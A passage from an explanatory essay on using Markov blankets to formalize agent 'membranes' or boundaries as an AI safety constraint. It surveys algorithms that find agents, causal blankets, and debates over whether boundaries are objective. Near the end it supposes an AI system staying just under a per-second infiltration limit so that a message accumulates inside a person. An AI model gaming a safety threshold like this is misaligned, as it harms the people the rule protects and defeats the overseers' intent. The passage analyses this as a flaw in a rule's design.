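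This is the most direct answer to Eisenstat's argument, since the left-hand cell could be "object" after one hop and "environment" after the other. But a sudden hop would cause trouble for the algorithm, because an element can't switch from object to environment without being boundary in between. The time steps must therefore be short enough to capture the grasshopper's skin passing through each cell. The general theory also lets the boundary's state affect how the labels change, which would be needed to model an agent that moves in response to stimuli. Beck and Ramstead dropped this from the version they tested to make the calculation manageable.

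Other tests show how the algorithm can go wrong:

- On some runs with the fuse, it labelled the burnt part as the object. These solutions scored worse, so a comparison of scores rejects them.
- With Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls knock into one another, the most common solution made the moving balls the object. In the second most common, the stationary balls were the boundary and the balls swinging at either end were the object and the environment.
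- In a simulated cell, it found five objects, and these included a "disordered nucleus" and a "tight nucleus", which were the same nucleus at different times.

The last result matters most for an agent that changes. A person also changes a great deal between childhood and old age, and an AI system that protected people's boundaries would need to know that it was still dealing with the same person. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the algorithm to product design, raises the related concern that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

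Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), which links to Lakin's post, describes a program that looks specifically for agents. The program takes unlabelled data recorded over time and discards variables that hardly change. It groups the rest by how much information they share, then tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small leak. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into senses, actions and internal states.

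Zarncke tried this on simulated agents that follow simple rules. When they shared resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one agent. It also treated separate solar panels as a single agent if they responded to the sun in the same way. Merging would be a serious failure for Lakin's purposes. If the program counted two people who share a house as one agent because they interact all day, one could attack the other without violating any boundary between agents.

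Zarncke proposes handling movement with quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, much like skin temperature, but the program's steps do not include a search for them. Zarncke also says the method does not yet find agents in real-world data, partly because it needs detailed observations of an agent's internals, and "for sure we can't look into humans". Lakin's measure needs the same observations, because its formula includes Hₜ. An AI system would have to know a person's internal state to check that nothing had infiltrated them, and getting that knowledge could require the loss of privacy that Lakin hoped to avoid.

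*Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (2026), which is not about agents, uses Markov blankets to divide a series of measurements into periods with different causal relationships. The method works on simulated data and on records from monitoring computer systems, but so far only with two or three kinds of period and linear relationships. Measurements are hardest to classify at the switch between periods, where information about the blanket is lost. An attack that overrides someone's normal functioning is a switch of this kind, so a detector built this way might be least reliable when the violation begins.

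### Memory and causal blankets

Memory, like movement, can break an agent's Markov blanket. A LessWrong commenter imagined someone who learns a perfect weather forecast for the next month, enters a sealed bunker and keeps count of the days. The person's beliefs continue to match the weather, even though nothing passes between the person and the outside. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) state the problem generally in *Causal blankets*. If a blanket separates the inside from the outside at a given moment, the inside can't share more information with the outside than it shares with the blanket. Old memories break this rule because they can contain information about the world without affecting current senses or actions.

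An hour after someone looks at a flipped fair coin, their senses carry no trace of it, but their memory of the result still shares one bit of information with the coin. The senses are therefore not a Markov blanket at that moment. But Lakin's measure of infiltration is zero, because the memory is already part of the person's present state. The objection defeats a blanket defined at a single instant, but not this measure, which Lakin and Critch use to detect violations.

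We could also deal with memory by including the boundary's whole history in the blanket, so that it covers the moment when the forecast arrived. Beck and Ramstead define blankets this way. But this can fail if both sides act on the same part of the boundary. For example, people may be able to push a door from either side. If someone inside is pushing and the door doesn't move, someone outside is probably pushing back, so watching the door makes each side informative about the other.

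Critch's separate active and passive boundaries avoid this, but Lakin's single variable B depends on both the person and the environment, so the environment belongs to the person's Markov blanket, just as the sprinkler belonged to the blanket of "rain". B alone need not be a blanket. The infiltration formula still gives the right answer for the door, but merging the two parts has more serious drawbacks than Lakin's post suggests.

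Aguilera and Buckley (2022) make a broader criticism in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*. The intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time, whereas living things and their surroundings constantly affect each other. Aguilera and Buckley expect true blankets to be highly unusual because this interaction links the two sides so thoroughly.

Rosas and colleagues propose a replacement called a causal blanket, which is defined for two interacting processes, such as an agent and its environment. For the agent, we group its possible histories by what they predict the environment will do next, given the environment's own past. The group containing the agent's actual history is the active part of the blanket, and it records everything about the agent's past that makes a difference to the environment's next step. Grouping the environment's histories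 in the same way, by what they predict about the agent, gives the sensory part. Memories that affect nothing outside can stay inside the agent, and neither process has to settle into a steady pattern.

A causal blanket covers only influence from one moment to the next. If the agent and the environment change together in a way that neither past predicts, the blanket does not account for the connection. This can happen just because measurements are too far apart. If an AI system checked on someone once a day, an intrusion and its effects might both fall between two checks. And if the system can't observe everything, the blanket describes which past events are useful for prediction, but may not predict what would happen if someone intervened.

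Rosas and colleagues prove that a causal blanket always exists and is essentially unique, but only once someone has divided the world into the two processes. For the grasshopper, that means deciding which process is the grasshopper.

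## Are these boundaries in the world, or drawn by the observer?

Lakin hoped that people who disagree about values could still agree about where one agent ends and the rest of the world begins. That would be hard if each observer drew the line in a different place. Three questions matter here, and answering one doesn't settle the others:

- Does a blanket exist apart from anyone's model?
- Which of the many blankets is the agent's?
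- How sharp is its edge?

Mountains, for example, exist whether or not anyone maps them, but geographers can disagree about whether two peaks are one mountain and where a mountain stops.

### Map and territory

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues accuse researchers who follow Friston of mistaking a modelling tool for a thing in the world. In statistics, a Markov blanket is part of a Bayesian network, which is a scientist's simplified description of something. They call this kind a "Pearl blanket". In Friston's work and much that followed it, the blanket became a physical boundary that an organism must maintain to exist. They call this kind a "Friston blanket". The success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence for Friston blankets, which need further assumptions about the world.

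Friston's simulated soup shows how such assumptions enter the analysis. To find the blanket, Friston first represented the soup as a network that included only the electrochemical interactions between particles. The particles also exerted mechanical forces on one another, and Bruineberg and colleagues found no justification for leaving these forces out.

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg deliberately, by sending a command from the brain to the same neurons. Suppose we treat the brain's command as the inside. The spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is their other parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket, just as the sprinkler was part of the blanket of "rain". Moving the neurons to the inside doesn't help, because the child is then the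 leg's movement, and anyone who kicks the leg becomes part of the blanket.

The blanket also depends on how much detail the network includes. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add these steps to the network, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket. We could keep adding causes closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. Scientists usually choose the simplest network that accounts for their data, so the blanket depends partly on which data they have.

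*Bayesian realism and structural representation*, a published reply by Kiefer and Hohwy, defends the idea that blankets are real. Contour lines are on the map and not on the hillside, but they describe the hill's real height. In the same way, a blanket in a network can describe a real pattern of dependence. Scientists may choose a pattern because it interests them, but this shows only that there are many patterns, not that any is imaginary.

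That seems right, but other defenders of Friston's theory respond differently. In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different settings, much as 1 is the same number whether we are counting sheep or measuring lengths. But he favours the view that all scientific models, including models of an organism's boundary, are useful fictions. In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) deny that the theory confuses map and territory. They describe it as a map of things that themselves behave like maps, because their internal states reflect their surroundings. But their mathematics starts from a division into internal, blanket and external states, so an AI system can't use it to decide which division to use.

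The earlier coin example, without the leak, shows how a blanket can be real and still depend on the observer in practice. The boundary B screens the inside V from the coin E completely, whoever is watching. Now suppose an observer reads B through an instrument that is right 90% of the time, and the reading is heads. V will be heads with probability 0.89 if the coin was heads, but only 0.5 if it was tails. The coin therefore seems to affect V by some route that bypasses the boundary, and the apparent leak is

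H(0.82) − [0.82 × H(0.89) + 0.18 × H(0.5)] ≈ 0.680 − 0.589 ≈ 0.09 bits.

This is more than four times the 0.02 bits we found when V actually bypassed the boundary a fifth of the time. Two AI systems with different instruments could disagree about whether anything had infiltrated a person, even though the question had a correct answer.

### Lakin on objectivity

Lakin's position shifted between 2023 and early 2024. Before the main post, Lakin co-wrote *“Membranes” is better terminology than “boundaries” alone*, which distinguishes membranes from the boundaries people set for one another. Someone who says that being yelled at crosses their boundaries is expressing a preference, and others might set a different rule. A membrane, by contrast, is supposed to be "independent of any particular agent".

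In the comments, Lakin called membranes universal and "observable by all(?) observers" (the question mark is Lakin's). A reader had asked about someone who threatens to shoot anyone who says a certain thing. Lakin replied that if threats could create a membrane, Lakin could draw one around the reader and shoot people who tried to talk to them. Lakin added that the reader would probably fight back, because Lakin has no natural sovereignty over them. As a test, Lakin proposed that we know other people are sovereign because we run into trouble when we try to control them, whereas "I can control rocks just fine." The result of this test depends on how powerful the tester is, so Lakin's idea already gave the observer a role.

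The first version of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, from September 2023, called the separation between people and their environment "~objective (or ~intersubjective)". "Intersubjective" means roughly that different observers would agree about it. The main premise was that someone could observe the separation from outside. Lakin later cut this passage, but not because of a change of mind about objectivity. When a reader described the boundary as a subjective line in the sand and suggested defining it to fit human values, Lakin replied, "I really don't think it's (straightforwardly) subjective."

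By January 2024, in what seems to be Lakin's second reply to the seven cases on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin no longer considered piercing "a necessarily objective phenomenon", because it isn't visible from every perspective. Lakin thought people could still prevent it by asking who would be best placed to stop an event if it were a piercing, rather than deciding whether it was one. Usually this is the person affected, who can act without anyone else's agreement. Society can agree on exceptions, such as the air horn.

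This is a sensible way for people to deal with one another, but it is hard to turn into a rule for an AI system. The system has to decide whether an action is allowed, and Lakin's suggestion avoids that decision. The system could follow whatever society has agreed, but such agreements look a lot like the social rules Lakin wanted to keep separate from membranes.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, from February 2024, davidad suggested that boundaries could help an AI system identify humans and treat them as players in a cooperative game. Otherwise, the system might understand their insides so well that it saw them as "NPCs", video game characters that no player controls. Lakin responded that how sovereign someone is to you depends on how little you know about what is going on inside them. If you could run a detailed scan of someone's brain as a simulation, you would know so much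 that they would no longer be sovereign to you, and "the boundaries abstraction falls apart". Another comment, apparently also Lakin's, compares gaining this knowledge to decrypting a message without the key, which is possible in theory but not in practice, and still calls boundaries "intersubjectively definable".

Most of these remarks are consistent if sovereignty is a relation between two agents. A lock may keep out a burglar but not a locksmith, and both facts are objective. Sovereignty could similarly depend on the observer without being subjective, and some observers might fail to notice a piercing. But Lakin would have to give up the early claim that a membrane is independent of any particular agent, or distinguish the membrane from sovereignty.

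Infiltration and sovereignty, in Lakin's sense, seem to be separate, because his formula for infiltration has no term for the observer's knowledge. Scanning someone's brain takes information out of them, so their sovereignty could disappear while infiltration stayed at zero. Making sovereignty depend on the observer's knowledge would be bad for safety, since people would most need protection from an AI system that could simulate them. Davidad's suggestion is better in this respect, because the system would treat people as players no matter how well it could predict them.

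### Which blanket is the agent's?

Even if every blanket is real, an AI system needs to know which ones to protect. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy had argued that the mind's blanket runs through the sensory receptors on the input side and mainly the spinal cord on the output side. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that living things have no single or fixed boundary. Blankets lie within larger blankets, and they can change during a creature's life, as when a caterpillar grows wings. Clark says theorists emphasise different boundaries depending on what they want to explain.

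Once we have chosen an inside, requiring the smallest possible blanket excludes redundant variables. But this requirement doesn't determine which inside to choose, because a heart cell, a heart, a person and a household would each have a smallest blanket.

Some things with Markov blankets are not agents. A rock's surface separates its inside from its surroundings and may last far longer than a person's skin. Lakin answers that a real membrane maintains itself. Unlike skin, a cracked rock does not heal. The post on terminology contrasts a line drawn in the sand with an "autopoietic" boundary, meaning one that a living thing produces and defends because it would die otherwise. In the comments, Lakin said that what distinguishes a cell from its environment is not its ion channels but "the force of agency that's constructing and maintaining the boundary".

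One reason to prefer the word "membrane" was that a membrane is a physical thing that lets some substances through and stops others, while anyone can declare a boundary. A drawback, according to the post, is that people may not realise a membrane can also be informational.

Requiring self-maintenance excludes rocks, but it also seems to exclude the fence and the firewall on Lakin's own topic page, since people have to maintain them. Lakin noticed a similar problem with another of Critch's examples, work-life balance, and could not see where its membrane was. Tumours and infectious bacteria do maintain themselves, so an AI system would need some further reason to side with the patient.

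The formula for infiltration does not measure self-maintenance either, so a rock and a person could get the same score. Critch's definition included self-maintenance in the part about decisions, which Lakin left out. Kiefer and Hohwy regard maintenance as the interesting part of Friston's theory. They say we can distinguish organisms from their environments "well enough without it". People can make this distinction, but Lakin wanted an AI system to be able to make it too.

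Groups also maintain themselves. In the comments on *Protecting agent boundaries*, one reader pointed out that killing someone's family could harm that person without piercing their membrane. Someone suggested in reply that the family has a membrane of its own, and the first reader extended this to friendships, parties, companies and cities. The reader asked whether two friends who work well together form a new being whose membrane needs protection. Lakin's post had already said that many membranes exist that people don't value.

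Protecting all of them would have strange results. A party has to end, and the reader acknowledged that a group can break up without its members seeing this as a failure. If a daughter wants to leave a controlling family, protecting the family's membrane could mean stopping her. The reader wanted a general method for weighting each membrane, one that would identify bacteria, animals and people and give individual humans most of the weight without anyone specifying this in advance.

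Lakin asked, "But why shouldn't it be hardcoded?" The reader conceded that hardcoding might serve as a backstop but wondered about dogs and about people left out of the protected group, such as those outside a particular state.

Lakin's question is a good one, because no method described so far picks out humans by itself, and a list of whom to protect is much shorter than a list of what each of them wants. Davidad's main plan was similar, since humans would help build the AI system's account of what exists. But choosing whom to list is a judgement about values, so people would still have to agree on some values. A commenter on the dialogue with davidad raised harder cases, asking when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia is always a violation if the boundary depends on the body's continued metabolism. The commenter suggested that an AI system could adopt the boundaries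 that existing law protects. That would make the system easier to introduce, but it would also fail to protect whatever the law leaves out.

### How sharp is the edge?

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* admits that the arrows missing from Lakin's diagram exist in reality. Viruses in the air may affect you in ways you cannot control, and your brain waves spread into the fields around you. Lakin answers that agents work to reduce this leakage. People would strengthen their immunity to viruses if they could do so easily. If they thought someone was close to predicting them and disliked it, they would probably take evasive action. Lakin describes people as part of their environment but "actively seeking to de-embed themselves" from it.

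This helps to explain why a leaky boundary can still belong to someone, just as a boat with a small leak is still a boat while its crew keeps bailing. It doesn't determine how much leakage is acceptable, and people don't always want less of it. Someone drinking wine, for example, may want a chemical from the environment to change their brain.

The number of things that have blankets also depends on how strictly we define a blanket. Aguilera and Buckley expect true blankets to be highly unusual in living systems. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a defence of Friston's theory, reports that essentially all systems have blankets once they have enough dimensions, or separate quantities that can vary. But these are "soft blankets", which allow some leakage. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because true blankets allow none. Since nearly every complicated system has a soft blanket,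 having one is poor evidence that something is an agent.

A reader asked Lakin whether the boundary of consciousness encloses the brain, the whole body, the body with its microbes, or a person together with a prosthetic limb, a search engine and a note-taking app. Lakin was puzzled that people ask where the boundary is, and described something like a map of hills. More closely connected things lie nearer each other, and height represents communication bandwidth, meaning the ability to sense and control. The bandwidth between your brain and your arm is extremely high, so they are part of a tall hill. The app is lower down. You could cut out one hill and call it Bob, but you would lose a lot of detail.

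The picture gave Lakin "qualms" about the words "membranes" and "boundaries", because the real structure seemed more continuous, but Lakin kept "membranes" for the time being as a useful anchor. The picture also fits the point about contour lines, since a hill's height is real even if somebody has to choose which contour marks Bob's boundary.

Bandwidth would sometimes put that contour in an odd place. Most people can sense and control their phone much better than their liver, so a contour low enough to include the liver might also include the phone. Bandwidth also isn't a measure of infiltration. A conversation with a friend may carry a lot of information, but it goes through the senses and is not a violation.

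A rule can set a limit on something that varies by degree, as drink-driving laws do for blood alcohol even though no sharp line separates sober drivers from drunk ones. Lakin's rule would need a limit too, because a ban on all infiltration would forbid breathing near other people. The commenter who raised euthanasia also asked which toxins, and how much of them, you could give someone before it became a violation, using the examples of the carbon dioxide in your breath, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol. Measuring how much information bypasses the boundary wouldn't settle this. Lawmakers choose an alcohol limit by looking at the harm drunk drivers do, and whoever set a limit on infiltration would have to look at harm too.

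Measurement error makes the choice harder. In the coin example, a limit of 0.05 bits would allow the real leak of 0.02 bits but flag the apparent leak of 0.09 bits, which came only from a faulty instrument.

An AI system could also stay just under the limit for a long time. If the rule allowed 0.01 bits of infiltration per second, the total could reach 864 bits in a day, enough for a message of about 100 characters to enter a person without passing through their senses. A daily cap would prevent this, but ordinary exposure to viruses and other people's breath would use up part of the allowance, and the amount would differ between a nurse and someone who rarely meets other people.

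A quantity like this is easier to use for comparing actions. If two plans would achieve the same thing, an AI system could choose the one with less infiltration without anyone having to say exactly where the person's boundary was. Davidad's prediction-error test already makes this kind of comparison. A rule against violations would still need people to choose a limit for cases where even the best plan involves a lot of infiltration.
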